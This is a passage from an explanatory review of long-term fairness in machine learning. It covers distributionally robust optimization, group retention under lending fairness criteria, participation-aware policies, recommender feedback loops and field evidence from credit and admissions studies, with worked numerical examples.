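This is decent evidence that the training method affects whether people say they want to keep using a system, but much weaker evidence about whether they would leave, because nobody in the experiment had a service to leave and the later rounds were simulated. The workers were also copying tweets assigned to them, so many may not have spoken the dialect they were typing. People who write in that dialect every day might care more about bad suggestions, or might already be used to ignoring them.

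### Outliers, wrong labels and hidden groups

DRO gives more weight to people with high losses, but a loss can be high because a record is wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues saw this problem and left open whether any method could protect unknown groups without also giving extra weight to bad data. They also called their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Lenders also face the problem of selective labels, because DRO can't give extra weight to missing repayment records.

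Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that outliers are a serious problem for DRO in practice. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, DRO had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off group, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training cases, DRO became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping a fifth of the remaining labels then hurt DRO's performance badly but ordinary training's only slightly.

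Their remedy is to set aside a small share of the highest losses at each training step and apply DRO to the rest. These are the accuracies for the worst-off group with the chi-squared version of DRO:

| Task | Average loss | DRO | DRO with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Blond hair in photos (CelebA) | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

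The gains from trimming on the two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments, are within the margin of error. The gains are bigger with a related method, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which minimizes the average loss among the worst-off share of the data. With CVaR, trimming raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on the CelebA photos and from 63.9% to 68.0% on the comments in CivilComments.

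Trimming is risky because it may remove a badly served minority. The smallest group in the photo dataset makes up about 0.8% of the images, and Zhai and colleagues trimmed 1% in several of their tests, which could have removed the entire group. It evidently didn't, since the worst group's accuracy rose, but a company without group labels would have no direct way to check.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows extra weight only for groups that a simple rule can pick out. Randomly mislabelled examples have no simple description, so the model doesn't concentrate on them. With noisy labels, the method clearly outperformed other approaches on photos of birds and faces. But the method doesn't protect a disadvantaged group that has no simple description.

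A company also has to choose among the many models it trains, which is hard without group labels. Zhai and colleagues used labels to pick the model with the best worst-group accuracy, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. The comparisons in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still use labels for this step, even for methods that train without them, so some of the reported success of label-free training depends on labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) presents a method that uses no group labels for training or selection, and reports results competitive with a method that uses them.

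### The method in 2026

In recent work, DRO without group labels still does better than ordinary training for the worst-off group, but much worse than methods that use group labels. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on CivilComments, using a simple linear classifier and 16 groups defined by which identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic.

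| Training method | Uses group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | No | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | No | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Worst labelled group (GroupDRO) | Yes | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Their extension of GroupDRO | Yes | 82.8% | 51.6% |

An accuracy of 25% is far better than 2%, but anyone in that group would still have good reason to leave. The choice of model may matter more than the choice of training method. Zhai and colleagues used a large pretrained language model on the same dataset and got a worst-group accuracy of about 65% with ordinary training alone, although their groups may not match these exactly.

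Sensitivity to bad data also remains a problem. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that if few losses lie near CVaR's cut-off, a tiny change in the data can make the cut-off jump, however large the dataset. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the trimming idea to models that predict how long something will last, such as a patient's survival or a customer's subscription. The method improved results for the worst-off groups and trained stably on contaminated data, where an earlier version of DRO did not. This at least partly answers Hashimoto and colleagues' open question, although the company still has to guess how much of its data is bad.

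Most of these tests use fixed datasets from which nobody can leave. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) simulated departures in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, and argue that DRO is short-sighted because it solves each round separately. In their main simulation, 40% of the minority group's potential users took part at the start. By the end, 32% did so under ordinary training and 28% under DRO, compared with 92% under a method that planned ahead using a model of how users respond. But planning ahead barely helped when they based the simulated users on real census records. In that simulation, 32% of the minority group's potential users took part at the end under the planning method, compared with 29% under both ordinary training and DRO.

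## Which fairness rule keeps a group from leaving?

The company in Hashimoto and colleagues' model doesn't know who belongs to which group. A lender that does know can apply a fairness criterion each time it sets its cut-offs, but this often fails to keep both groups applying. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, by Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, shows that a criterion keeps the groups' shares steady only if it equalizes the factors that make people leave, such as the rate of wrong decisions.

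### Four rules for the same applicants

The lender in this model repeatedly chooses the cut-offs that give the fewest wrong decisions about its current applicants while meeting a fairness criterion. A decision is wrong if the lender lends to someone who defaults or refuses someone who would repay. A group's loss is the share of its members who get a wrong decision. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and repayment is easier to predict in group A.

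| Score | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 660 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 620 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 580 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 40 |

The lender could use a common cut-off, demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized loss. Equal opportunity here means equal false positive rates, so the lender accepts from each group the same share of the people who would default. Equalized loss requires the same share of wrong decisions in each group.

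Suppose 100 people with this mix of scores join each group every round. The chance that a member leaves equals either the group's share of wrong decisions or its share of refusals. The last two columns give the sizes at which the groups settle.

| Rule | Cut-offs (A, B) | Wrong decisions (A, B) | Loans (A, B) | Size if errors drive people away (A, B) | Size if refusals do (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
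| Common cut-off, or equal false positive rates | 640, 640 | 10%, 30% | 50%, 30% | 1,000, 333 | 200, 143 |
| Demographic parity | 640, 600 | 10%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 1,000, 500 | 200, 200 |
| Equalized loss | 680, 600 | 20%, 20% | 30%, 50% | 500, 500 | 143, 200 |

A common cut-off of 640 suits group A's scores better than group B's. It happens to equalize false positive rates, because the lender accepts 5 of the 50 people in each group who would default. But it refuses only 5 of A's 50 good borrowers and 25 of B's. Demographic parity equalizes the number of loans but not how many go to people who would repay, so B still gets twice as many wrong decisions as A.

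When errors drive people away, only equalized loss keeps the groups the same size. When refusals drive them away, demographic parity keeps the sizes equal instead, and equalized loss makes group A shrink. In general, the rule should equalize whatever makes people leave.

### Why the shares keep moving the same way

With only four scores, the cut-offs in this example stay the same as the groups change size. With finer scores, the lender would adjust them each round in favour of the group that had grown. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues describe this with a monotonicity condition. Write α_A and α_B for the groups' shares, and ν_A and ν_B for their retention rates under the lender's best rule for those shares. With primes marking a second set of shares and rates, the condition is

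if α_A/α_B < α′_A/α′_B, then ν_A < ν′_A and ν_B > ν′_B.

In words, when A makes up more of the population, the lender's rule keeps more of A's members and fewer of B's.

The condition holds if people leave because of the same losses the lender minimizes, and if those losses change whenever the groups' shares do. Suppose A's share grows and the lender's new rule makes more errors in A than the old one did. The new rule must then make fewer errors in B, or the lender would have kept the old one. If accepting more errors in A for fewer in B is worthwhile now, it was even more worthwhile when A counted for less, so the old rule can't have been the best one.

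The groups' shares would keep changing for a while even if retention rates stayed constant. Suppose the lender starts with 100 people in each group, another 100 join each group every round, and the lender keeps 90% of A and 80% of B each round. In the third round, A has 100 newcomers, 90 people who joined a round earlier and 81 who joined at the start. B has 100, 80 and 64. B's share is smaller in older cohorts, and every round adds a still older one, so B's share of the total keeps falling.

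Under the monotonicity condition, that fall also raises A's retention rate and lowers B's, so B's share falls faster. The gap in retention rates widens every round. The proof assumes that the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and grow at first, as they would if the lender had just opened. If their retention rates are equal at the start, the shares never change.

### Other reasons for leaving

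People may also leave because the lender treats qualified and unqualified members of their own group too much alike. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues measure this treatment gap as the share of the group that gets loans and would repay, minus the share that gets loans and would default. With a cut-off of 640, the gap is 45 − 5 = 40 points in group A and 25 − 5 = 20 points in group B. When people leave for this reason, a common cut-off, demographic parity and equal false positive rates also fail to keep the groups' shares steady.

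The treatment gap always equals the share of the group that would repay minus the group's loss. Equalized loss therefore keeps the groups' shares steady in the example only because half of each group would repay. If 60% of A and 30% of B would repay, as in the table of twenty applicants, a lender that made no mistakes would produce gaps of 60 and 30 points, and B would shrink relative to A. To keep the shares steady, the lender would have to make mistakes in A on purpose. This makes the treatment gap a doubtful guide to policy, even if it describes some people's behaviour.

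Applicants may also compare themselves with others. In the lending simulation in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, they can see what happens to their contacts in a social network. They may stop applying after repeated unjust refusals, or when they notice that the lender refuses their group more often. Equal true positive rates would address the unjust refusals, and demographic parity would address the difference in refusal rates between groups.

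Sometimes none of the four criteria works. In one of Zhang, Khalili and colleagues' simulations, qualified and unqualified people each respond to the error rate for people like themselves. Suppose 50 good and 50 bad borrowers join each group every round, and each type leaves at a rate equal to its error rate. In group A, the lender misjudges 30% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones. In group B, it misjudges 20% of each. The error rate among newcomers is 20% in both groups, but A settles at 667 members (167 good and 500 bad) and B at 500 (250 of each).

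### Equal errors through worse service

The second table shows a more basic weakness of equalized loss. No cut-off gets B's error rate below 20%, so the lender can equalize the rates only by making more mistakes in A. It raises A's cut-off to 680, which turns away 15 more good borrowers and avoids 5 defaults. Group A shrinks from 1,000 members to 500.

Group B gains nothing from this, because its cut-off, error rate and size are the same as under demographic parity. Only its share of the total has grown. Lowering A in the four-policy example had the same weakness. Robust optimization would give the lender no such reason to treat A worse.

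### Simulated departures

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues tested the criteria on invented groups with bell-shaped score distributions. They set each group's retention rate equal to the lender's accuracy for that group. Equalized loss kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals. Under the other three criteria, one group eventually made up most of the population, even in some runs where more people from the other group arrived. In the group that became the majority, 40% of members were qualified, compared with 60% in the other, but the lender made fewer mistakes about it. Small changes in arrivals could also greatly change the final shares.

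They then trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. They divided people by sex, race or nationality and simulated how the groups' shares would change. The dataset doesn't record departures, so they used the same kind of departure rule as before, with equal arrivals. The experiments therefore show what follows if errors drive people away, but not whether errors do so or how strongly. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues leave measuring real departures to future work.

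In another simulation, the lender had to learn its rule from the people who remained. The shrinking group then provided too few records to learn an accurate rule, which added to the group's losses and sped up its decline.

### When people's scores change too

So far, each group's mix of scores has stayed the same. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues also let decisions change that mix, and find that this can speed up the decline. Suppose A is growing and a higher cut-off suits A better than it suits B. As A grows, the lender raises both cut-offs, so it refuses more good borrowers and accepts fewer bad ones in each group.

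If good borrowers leave in response, the remaining applicants are less likely to repay, and the lender raises the cut-offs again. The new cut-offs are closer to the best one for A and further from the best for B, so B's members leave faster than they would if the mix of applicants had stayed constant.

The same thing can happen if good borrowers respond by improving their scores. Fewer of them then have middling scores, where good and bad borrowers overlap. An applicant with a middling score is then less likely to repay, so the lender raises its cut-offs further. In both cases the proof requires scores to change slowly compared with the lender's rule and the groups' sizes. This assumption seems reasonable for credit scores, but it excludes populations that improve quickly enough to catch up with the cut-off.

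### Working out the criterion from the reasons

A lender that knows how its decisions affect arrivals and departures can calculate a suitable criterion instead of picking one from a list. For each pair of cut-offs, it works out whether the groups' sizes would settle, and at what level. It then keeps the pairs that bring the ratio of the two sizes closest to the ratio of arrivals, and from these chooses the pair with the fewest errors.

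Zhang, Khalili and colleagues give an example in which applicants stay if they get loans, while the lender's accuracy determines how many newcomers apply. (The formula they print makes people who get loans more likely to leave, which contradicts their explanation.) If 100 people from each group consider applying every round, a group settles at

100 × (1 − error rate) / (1 − share accepted).

With the scores in the first table, cut-offs of 640 for A and 600 for B lead to 100 × 0.9/0.5 = 180 members of A and 100 × 0.8/0.5 = 160 of B. The lender can make the sizes exactly equal only by refusing everyone, which leaves 50 members in each group. If it lets the ratio of the sizes differ from 1 by up to 12.5%, it can use 640 and 600 and make far fewer errors. A looser limit can therefore be much better for both groups than a strict one.

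The calculation covers only the sizes the groups settle at. In the simulations, the groups' shares were always out of proportion at first, even when the lender followed a rule with a tight limit.

### Optimizing participation directly

A real lender rarely knows in advance how people will respond. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning this gradually. In its model, people in a fixed population decide each round whether to use a service, and each group's participation rate falls as its loss rises. The company minimizes its total loss over the people who take part, while keeping the variance of the groups' participation rates below a limit. With two groups, the variance is the square of half the gap between their rates, so a limit of 0.0025 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. Rates of 90% and 70% would exceed that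 limit, with a variance of 0.01.

The company changes its policy in small steps. It chooses each step by estimating how a slight change would affect total loss and participation, for instance by trying small random variations on different users. If the variance is above the limit, the next step must remove a set fraction of the excess. If that fraction is a fifth, a company with a variance of 0.01 must aim to cut it by 0.0015. Once the variance is within the limit, the company concentrates on reducing its loss. Raab and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps and exact estimates, this process reaches a policy that meets the limit and that no small permitted change would improve.

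A company that assumes nobody will join or leave must also assume that nothing it does will change the gap in participation, so it can't plan to narrow that gap.

Raab and colleagues compared three methods using census data from Alabama and a set of film preferences. Their own method always ended with a policy that met the limit. Ordinary retraining and a method that accounted for the effect of participation on loss, but not on fairness, rarely did. In one of the census tests, ordinary retraining led to the largest participation gap of the three.

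Raab and colleagues also used an invented participation curve in these tests. They chose its settings and the starting points to show a variety of outcomes, so the success rates can't be taken as typical. They warn that participation may be very unequal for many steps before the method converges, and in one test the gap widened along the way. Like equalized loss, the variance limit can lead a company to serve one group worse if it can't serve the other any better.

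### Fairness that survives retraining

Many companies fully retrain a model on each new batch of data instead of updating it in small steps. They may eventually reach a performatively stable rule, which is one that further retraining doesn't change. Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that under a stable rule, some groups can almost disappear from the population, and the model's loss can differ greatly between the groups that remain.

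The usual remedies add a penalty for unfairness or give more weight to some groups' data. Jin and colleagues find that these often fail because they stop retraining from reaching a stable rule. This is probably because convergence proofs require the best rule to change gradually as the population changes, and an added penalty can make it change abruptly. Jin and colleagues instead build fairness into training using methods proven to keep retraining stable. The 2024 version of their paper lists extending these methods to deep learning as future work, so the guarantees may not cover the large models that many online services use.

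### Several providers

People who leave one lender may go to another. If one lender in the example uses a cut-off of 640 for everybody and another uses 600, group A gets fewer wrong decisions from the first (10% rather than 25%) and group B gets fewer from the second (20% rather than 30%). Each group can then use the lender that serves it better, without either lender setting separate cut-offs for the two groups.

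Dean and colleagues explain why services tend to specialize like this. They add up everyone's loss across all services. When a service retrains, it reduces its current users' loss, and when users switch, they reduce their own. The total therefore never rises, and it normally settles only once the services have specialized.

But the total loss may settle far above its minimum. Suppose 400 people want the answer 0, 400 want 1 and 100 want 5, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the answer they get. Two services could answer 0.5 and 5, for a total loss of 200. They could also settle on 0 and 1.8, with the people who want 1 and 5 sharing the second service. The total loss is then 1,280, most of it borne by the smallest group, but nobody would do better by switching services.

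A new competitor can break up such an arrangement. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues started with two services and repeatedly split one in half. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, although some groups ended up worse off than before.

They also simulated three services that predicted commuting times for six racial groups in California, the smallest with 1.2% of the population. Each group ended up using a single service. This may improve predictions, but it also segregates people by race, which could be harmful in schools or housing.

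### Exposure and activity in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) analyses them with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems with feedback. Users who get good recommendations are more active, and the system learns more from active users, so it serves them better. A system that maximizes immediate engagement therefore tends to favour the group that is already more active.

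They illustrate the effect on group sizes with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. Each round, 40% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2 get a recommendation, and everyone else leaves. New users immediately replace those who leave. A newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share, because people tend to join services where they find others like themselves. On average, Group 1's share falls from 49.5% to 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty.

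The mix of newcomers makes a large difference. If equal numbers from each group joined every round, as in the lending example, Group 1 would settle at about 45% of users. When newcomers have the same group mix as current users, nothing replenishes the shrinking group, and it can disappear.

Content creators can leave too. In another example, two groups of 100 users both like Creator 1 best, and a third group of 10 users prefers Creator 2. Nobody much likes Creator 3. If the system shows each user their favourite, Creator 2 gets under 5% of recommendations. Creators in this example usually quit if they get less than 10%, so Creator 2 probably leaves. The third group's best available option then drops in value from 0.9 to 0.2.

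The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum share of recommendations. If the minimum is 24 of the 210, Creator 2 will probably stay, but the platform also has to give 24 recommendations to Creator 3, and the immediate value to users falls by about 15%. The platform could instead guarantee recommendations in proportion to how much users value each creator's work, which De Pasquale and colleagues call a minimum level of opportunity. Creator 2 can then get the same 24 recommendations while Creator 3 gets fewer than one, and the immediate value to users falls by only about 4%.

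The second rule looks better here because it keeps the creator whom some users would miss. But De Pasquale and colleagues point out that Creator 3 might be the only source of a particular viewpoint, or might improve with more support. Their simulations are deliberately simple, and they say that a major obstacle to using such methods on real platforms is the lack of validated models of user and creator behavior.

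## Have these effects been observed outside models?

Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues assumed in their simulations that people leave at a rate equal to the lender's error rate. Economists have measured how loans affect real borrowers, in one case by giving out loans at random. The evidence on who leaves is more scattered, and most of it concerns people who were refused or expected to be, whether or not the refusal was an error.

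### A second chance by lottery

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender that made four-month loans at about 200% a year. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. In late 2004, loan officers sorted the new applicants they had refused into hopeless cases and marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the 787 marginal applicants for approval, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest. The officers often ignored these selections because bad loans could cost them money. Of the 325 selected applicants, 53% got a loan, compared with 2% of the other 462.

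One and two years later, the two groups had almost the same average credit score, around 630. The second-chance group was 1.5 points ahead after one year and 0.7 points ahead after two, with a margin of error of about nine points.

This result is compatible with the large score changes in Liu and colleagues' model. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, and nearly all the rest were seriously overdue. With the model's numbers, the average borrower should gain 0.715 × 75 − 0.285 × 150, or about 11 points. Only about half of the second-chance group got a loan because of the experiment, so its average should rise by five or six points, which is within the margin of error. The lottery determined who got loans but not who repaid them, so a small average change could combine a gain for most borrowers with a larger loss for the others.

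The experiment rules out a large drop in the average score. If repaying had added nothing and a default had still lowered a score by 150 points, the second-chance group's average would have dropped by about 22 points.

These averages leave out people whose credit history was too thin for a score, and the loans changed which people had one. In the second-chance group, applicants were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a score after one year and 5.9 points more likely after two. Having a score raised an applicant's chance of approval by 19%. Liu and colleagues' model does not include this benefit because everyone in it already has a score.

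The experiment gives less support to the model's assumption that a refusal does no harm. All the applicants had jobs when they applied. Surveyors reached 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later, and found that applicants in the second-chance group were 11 percentage points more likely to be working. Their households were about 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people through emergencies that would have stopped them getting to work. However, mental health was somewhat worse in the second-chance group.

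So refused applicants missed out on benefits that their credit scores did not reflect. Among people who had a score, higher scores were associated with slightly lower well-being on the survey's overall index (a correlation of −0.10). At least in this market, a group's mean score is a poor measure of its members' well-being.

The lender also profited, earning about 201 rand ($32) on each marginal loan after staff costs, compared with 284 rand on each loan to a new customer whom its officers approved in the usual way. The officers had been turning away profitable customers, much like the lender in Liu and colleagues' model that underestimates a group. A fairness criterion is more likely to help in that case. But the marginal applicants were not a disadvantaged group that the lender had singled out, so the experiment doesn't show that lenders underestimate such groups in particular.

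### When the loan itself lowers the score

In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan changes a score only once the borrower repays or defaults. In *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017) found that some British loans lowered scores before either happened. They studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a chain of 23 shops, which typically lent £200 for six months and charged an average of more than 700% a year. The shops assigned applicants to loan officers at random, and some officers approved more people than others, so whether an applicant got a loan depended partly on luck. This let the researchers separate the effect of the loan from the effect of being the kind of person who takes one.

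Taking a loan cut the average applicant's credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter, or about 25 points from an average of 539. The borrowers' repayment records that quarter were no worse than they would have been without the loan, so missed payments don't explain the drop. It probably happened because credit bureaus treat such a loan as a sign of financial trouble.

The result was different for applicants near the lender's minimum credit score. Those just above the minimum were about 25 percentage points more likely to take a loan than those just below it, but the two groups' scores didn't differ immediately afterwards or a year later. These applicants already had poor scores, so one more bad sign made little difference.

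The 2017 draft also reported that the average applicant defaulted more often after taking a loan. The later version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2020), finds no effect on later repayment, although the loans still reduced people's scores and the credit they got from banks. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, this is a feature loop without an individual loop, because the borrowers' records got worse while their ability to repay stayed the same.

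In both the British and South African studies, a loan changed the average score very little near the cut-off. Away from the cut-off, the British result fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' model, which assumes that people with higher scores gain more from a loan. In the British study, people with the lowest scores lost nothing, while the average applicant lost 25 points. If the loss kept growing with the score, a lender that started with its best applicants would lower the group's mean score from the first loan, and the outcome curve would have no peak. But loans at 700% are an extreme case, and a cheaper bank loan might not carry the same stigma.

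The effect also depends on whether the lender reports its loans. Liberman and colleagues cite American research that found payday loans, which the main credit bureaus don't record, had no effect on later scores. "Buy Now, Pay Later" plans, which let shoppers spread a purchase over several payments, didn't affect scores in 2025 either. Yet 53% of their users wrongly believed that paying on time helped their score, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026). For these plans, the model should add zero points for repayment instead of 75.

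A short study can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Chava, Paradkar and Zhang compared Americans who borrowed through online lending marketplaces with neighbours whose credit records had looked the same. Relative to neighbours who had sought bank credit without getting it, the marketplace borrowers' credit scores rose by 21 points at first. But the borrowers were 96% more likely to default over the next two years. The loans weren't assigned at random, so the borrowers may have differed from their neighbours in ways that credit records don't show. But Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, also found that borrowing brought only brief relief. They used data on 99% of the payday loans approved in Britain over two years, and compared people on either side of an approval cut-off.

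### A ban that changed who applied

College admissions offer evidence on how acceptance affects students and on who stops applying. California's Proposition 209 ended race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities, starting with students who entered in autumn 1998. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) links everyone who applied to the University of California as a freshman between 1994 and 2002 to their later degrees and their wages in California. It measures how these outcomes changed for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants relative to white and Asian applicants with similar grades and test scores.

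The students who now went to less selective colleges did worse there, not better as the mismatch hypothesis predicts. Among the quarter with the weakest academic records, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points. Across all applicants from the affected groups, average wages between ages 24 and 34 fell by about 5%. The loss was concentrated among Hispanic applicants, and Bleemer found no average wage loss among Black applicants. In Zhang, Tu and colleagues' terms, acceptance gave these students a leg-up.

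The ban also reduced applications to the university by about 250 a year from Black students and 900 a year from Hispanic students, after allowing for how applications changed among comparable students in other groups. Almost 80% of the missing applicants, or roughly 900 people a year, would probably have got into at least one campus.

This is the strongest evidence that changing a decision rule can drive a group away, and it closely matches Pagan and colleagues' sampling loop. But admission chances may explain only part of the drop, because the proposition also banned racial preferences in outreach and financial aid. These students also stayed away before the university decided anything about them, whereas in most of the models people leave after a decision.

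### Coming back after a refusal

*Leaning Out* (Brands and Fernandez-Mateo, 2017) used records from an executive search firm, a survey and an experiment to study whether executives would consider another job with an employer that had rejected them. According to London Business School's *How to stop women leaning out*, the research covered 10,000 senior executives competing for jobs in the UK. A past rejection made both men and women less willing to consider the employer again, but the effect was more than 1.5 times as strong for women.

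Brands and Fernandez-Mateo attribute the difference to perceived unfairness, and the experiment did not support the usual explanations that women avoid risk or lack confidence. Because few senior managers are women, a rejection is more likely to make a woman doubt that she belongs among them. She then cares more about being treated fairly and is less likely to feel that she was.

Researchers have found similar gaps in patenting and freelance work. WashU Olin's *The power of persistence* (2024) describes a study of American patent applications in which women were 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points less likely than men to continue after an early rejection. This difference accounted for over half of the gender gap in issued patents. Knowledge at Wharton reports on 700,000 applications for freelance work made between 2000 and 2012. Women rejected for programming and other IT jobs were less likely than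 rejected men to apply again. Employers and patent examiners don't reject people at random, so part of these gaps may come from differences in the rejections themselves.

The effect on a group's size depends on how often people face rejection. Suppose that each round, 100 men and 100 women apply for executive jobs for the first time. Of those rejected, 60% of the men and 40% of the women apply again, while those who get a job stop looking.

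| Share of applicants rejected | Men applying | Women applying | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 217 | 156 | 42% |
| 20% | 114 | 109 | 49% |

*Reject and Resubmit* analyses this kind of process and grounds the model in three real settings. It finds that the reapplication gap matters a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others, partly because rejection rates differ. London Business School's *Gender differences in reapplication*, a summary of the same work, adds that persuading more women to reapply can raise the rejection rate and leave fewer women applying in the long run.

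A lender's case differs because people who get a loan may apply for another. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants in each group, and 40% of refused men and 60% of refused women never return. If everyone else applies again and 100 newcomers join each group every round, the lender ends up with 500 male applicants and 333 female applicants. It meets demographic parity in every round, but the group of women is a third smaller, as it would be at any other refusal rate shared by both groups. To keep the groups equal, the lender would have to refuse women only two thirds as often as men.

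Zhang, Khalili and colleagues' advice to equalize whatever makes people leave therefore needs a qualification. Equal refusal rates keep the groups' sizes equal only if members of both groups are equally likely to give up after a refusal, which was not true of the executives in Brands and Fernandez-Mateo's study.

### Borrowers who expect a refusal

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York counts people as discouraged borrowers if they needed credit but didn't apply because they expected to be refused. In early 2025 they made up 8.5% of respondents to its survey, as Tanzi (2025) reports in *Americans see growing risk they’ll get turned down for loans*. EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* gives 6.6% for October 2024 and 8% for October 2025.

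These numbers are large compared with the refusals that lenders can see. In the Federal Reserve's separate survey of household well-being, 33% of adults applied for credit in 2025, and a third of those applicants, or about 11% of adults, got nothing or less than they had asked for. Discouraged borrowers are therefore almost as common as these applicants, but they don't appear in any lender's records.

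Credit conditions can change quickly, so a single survey is weak evidence of a trend. In the New York survey, the rejection rate reached a record 24.8% in October 2025. It had fallen to 15.9% by February 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *US credit applications hit four year high as families seek higher limits* (2026).

The household survey gives little support to the idea that frequent refusals make a whole group stop applying for credit. In 2025, lenders refused 54% of Black applicants or offered them less credit than they wanted, more than twice the rate for white applicants. A large racial gap in refusals has persisted for over a decade, yet Black adults applied for credit at about the same rate as white adults.

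Similar application rates could hide some discouragement if Black adults need to borrow more often. That seems plausible, since 48% of them carried a credit card balance at some point in the year, compared with 34% of white adults. People who give up on one lender can also try another, so a national survey can't show whether a particular lender is losing a group. Still, these figures would be hard to explain if the near-total departures seen in some simulations also happened in real lending.

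Small businesses report a much wider gap. The National Bankers Association, an American trade body, cites the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of small firms. Of the firms that didn't apply for financing, 32% of Black-owned firms said discouragement was the main reason, compared with 21% of Hispanic-owned and 8% of white-owned firms. The association blames past rejections and perceived bias, but the figures don't show how many of these firms had applied before or would have got a loan. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) also cautions that the survey isn't a random sample.

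### Unfair decisions and wrong decisions

An applicant who would have defaulted may leave in anger after a refusal, even if it was correct by the models' definition. Someone who gets a loan and then defaults has received a wrong decision, but is unlikely to complain about the approval. Equalizing error rates, as Zhang, Khalili and colleagues propose for one kind of departure, may therefore do little to keep people who leave because a decision felt unfair.

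Brands and Fernandez-Mateo measured how fair the process seemed to candidates, which doesn't show whether employers had rejected the right people. Bleemer comes closer to measuring a mistake, because most of the students who stopped applying would probably have got in somewhere. They either misjudged their chances or no longer wanted the places they could get. If misjudgment was the main reason, some of them would have applied if they'd had better information, even under the same admission rule. London Business School similarly advises employers to give rejected candidates useful feedback and check whether the process seems fair to them.

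Speech recognition should be a better test of the models in which errors drive people away, because users notice a mistake immediately. Developers can compare error rates across dialects by running a system on recordings, but the comparison doesn't show whether anyone stopped using it. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete experiment only simulated departures.

None of these field studies estimates how a group's retention changes with a model's error rate. That relationship determines whether the fair starting point in Hashimoto and colleagues' model is stable. To measure it, a company would have to record how often the system fails each user and whether that user is still active months later, then compare the results across groups. It could give a more accurate model to a random half of its users first, so that differences in retention between the halves could be attributed to the errors.

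These studies also don't follow a fairness rule through several rounds of use. The Californian data cover nine years of applicants, but they record the end of a policy that favoured disadvantaged groups, and introducing such a policy might not have the opposite effects. The South African lender merged into a bank holding company before it could apply the results, and Karlan and Zinman had no access to its later lending data, so they couldn't study what happens when a looser cut-off stays in place for years.

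## How can a policy that is fair over time be learned?

A lender choosing a policy for the next ten years has to predict how its applicants will respond, and field studies give it only a rough idea. Methods for learning long-term policies differ mainly in how much the lender must already know about those responses. Some require their exact probabilities, while others learn by trying out policies on real applicants.

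### Lending as a Markov decision process

Most of these methods treat lending as a Markov decision process. In the simplest version, the state is an applicant's group and credit score, the action is to lend or refuse, and the reward is the lender's profit. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible score next year, given the current score and the decision. A policy π gives the probability of lending in each state. The lender looks for the policy with the highest expected total

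E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is this year's profit, r₁ is next year's, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later profits count for less.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier loan to an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.395, or about 0.31, even though it loses money in the first year. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) similarly found that fairness seemed to reduce utility over a short horizon, but that the two goals were aligned over a long one.

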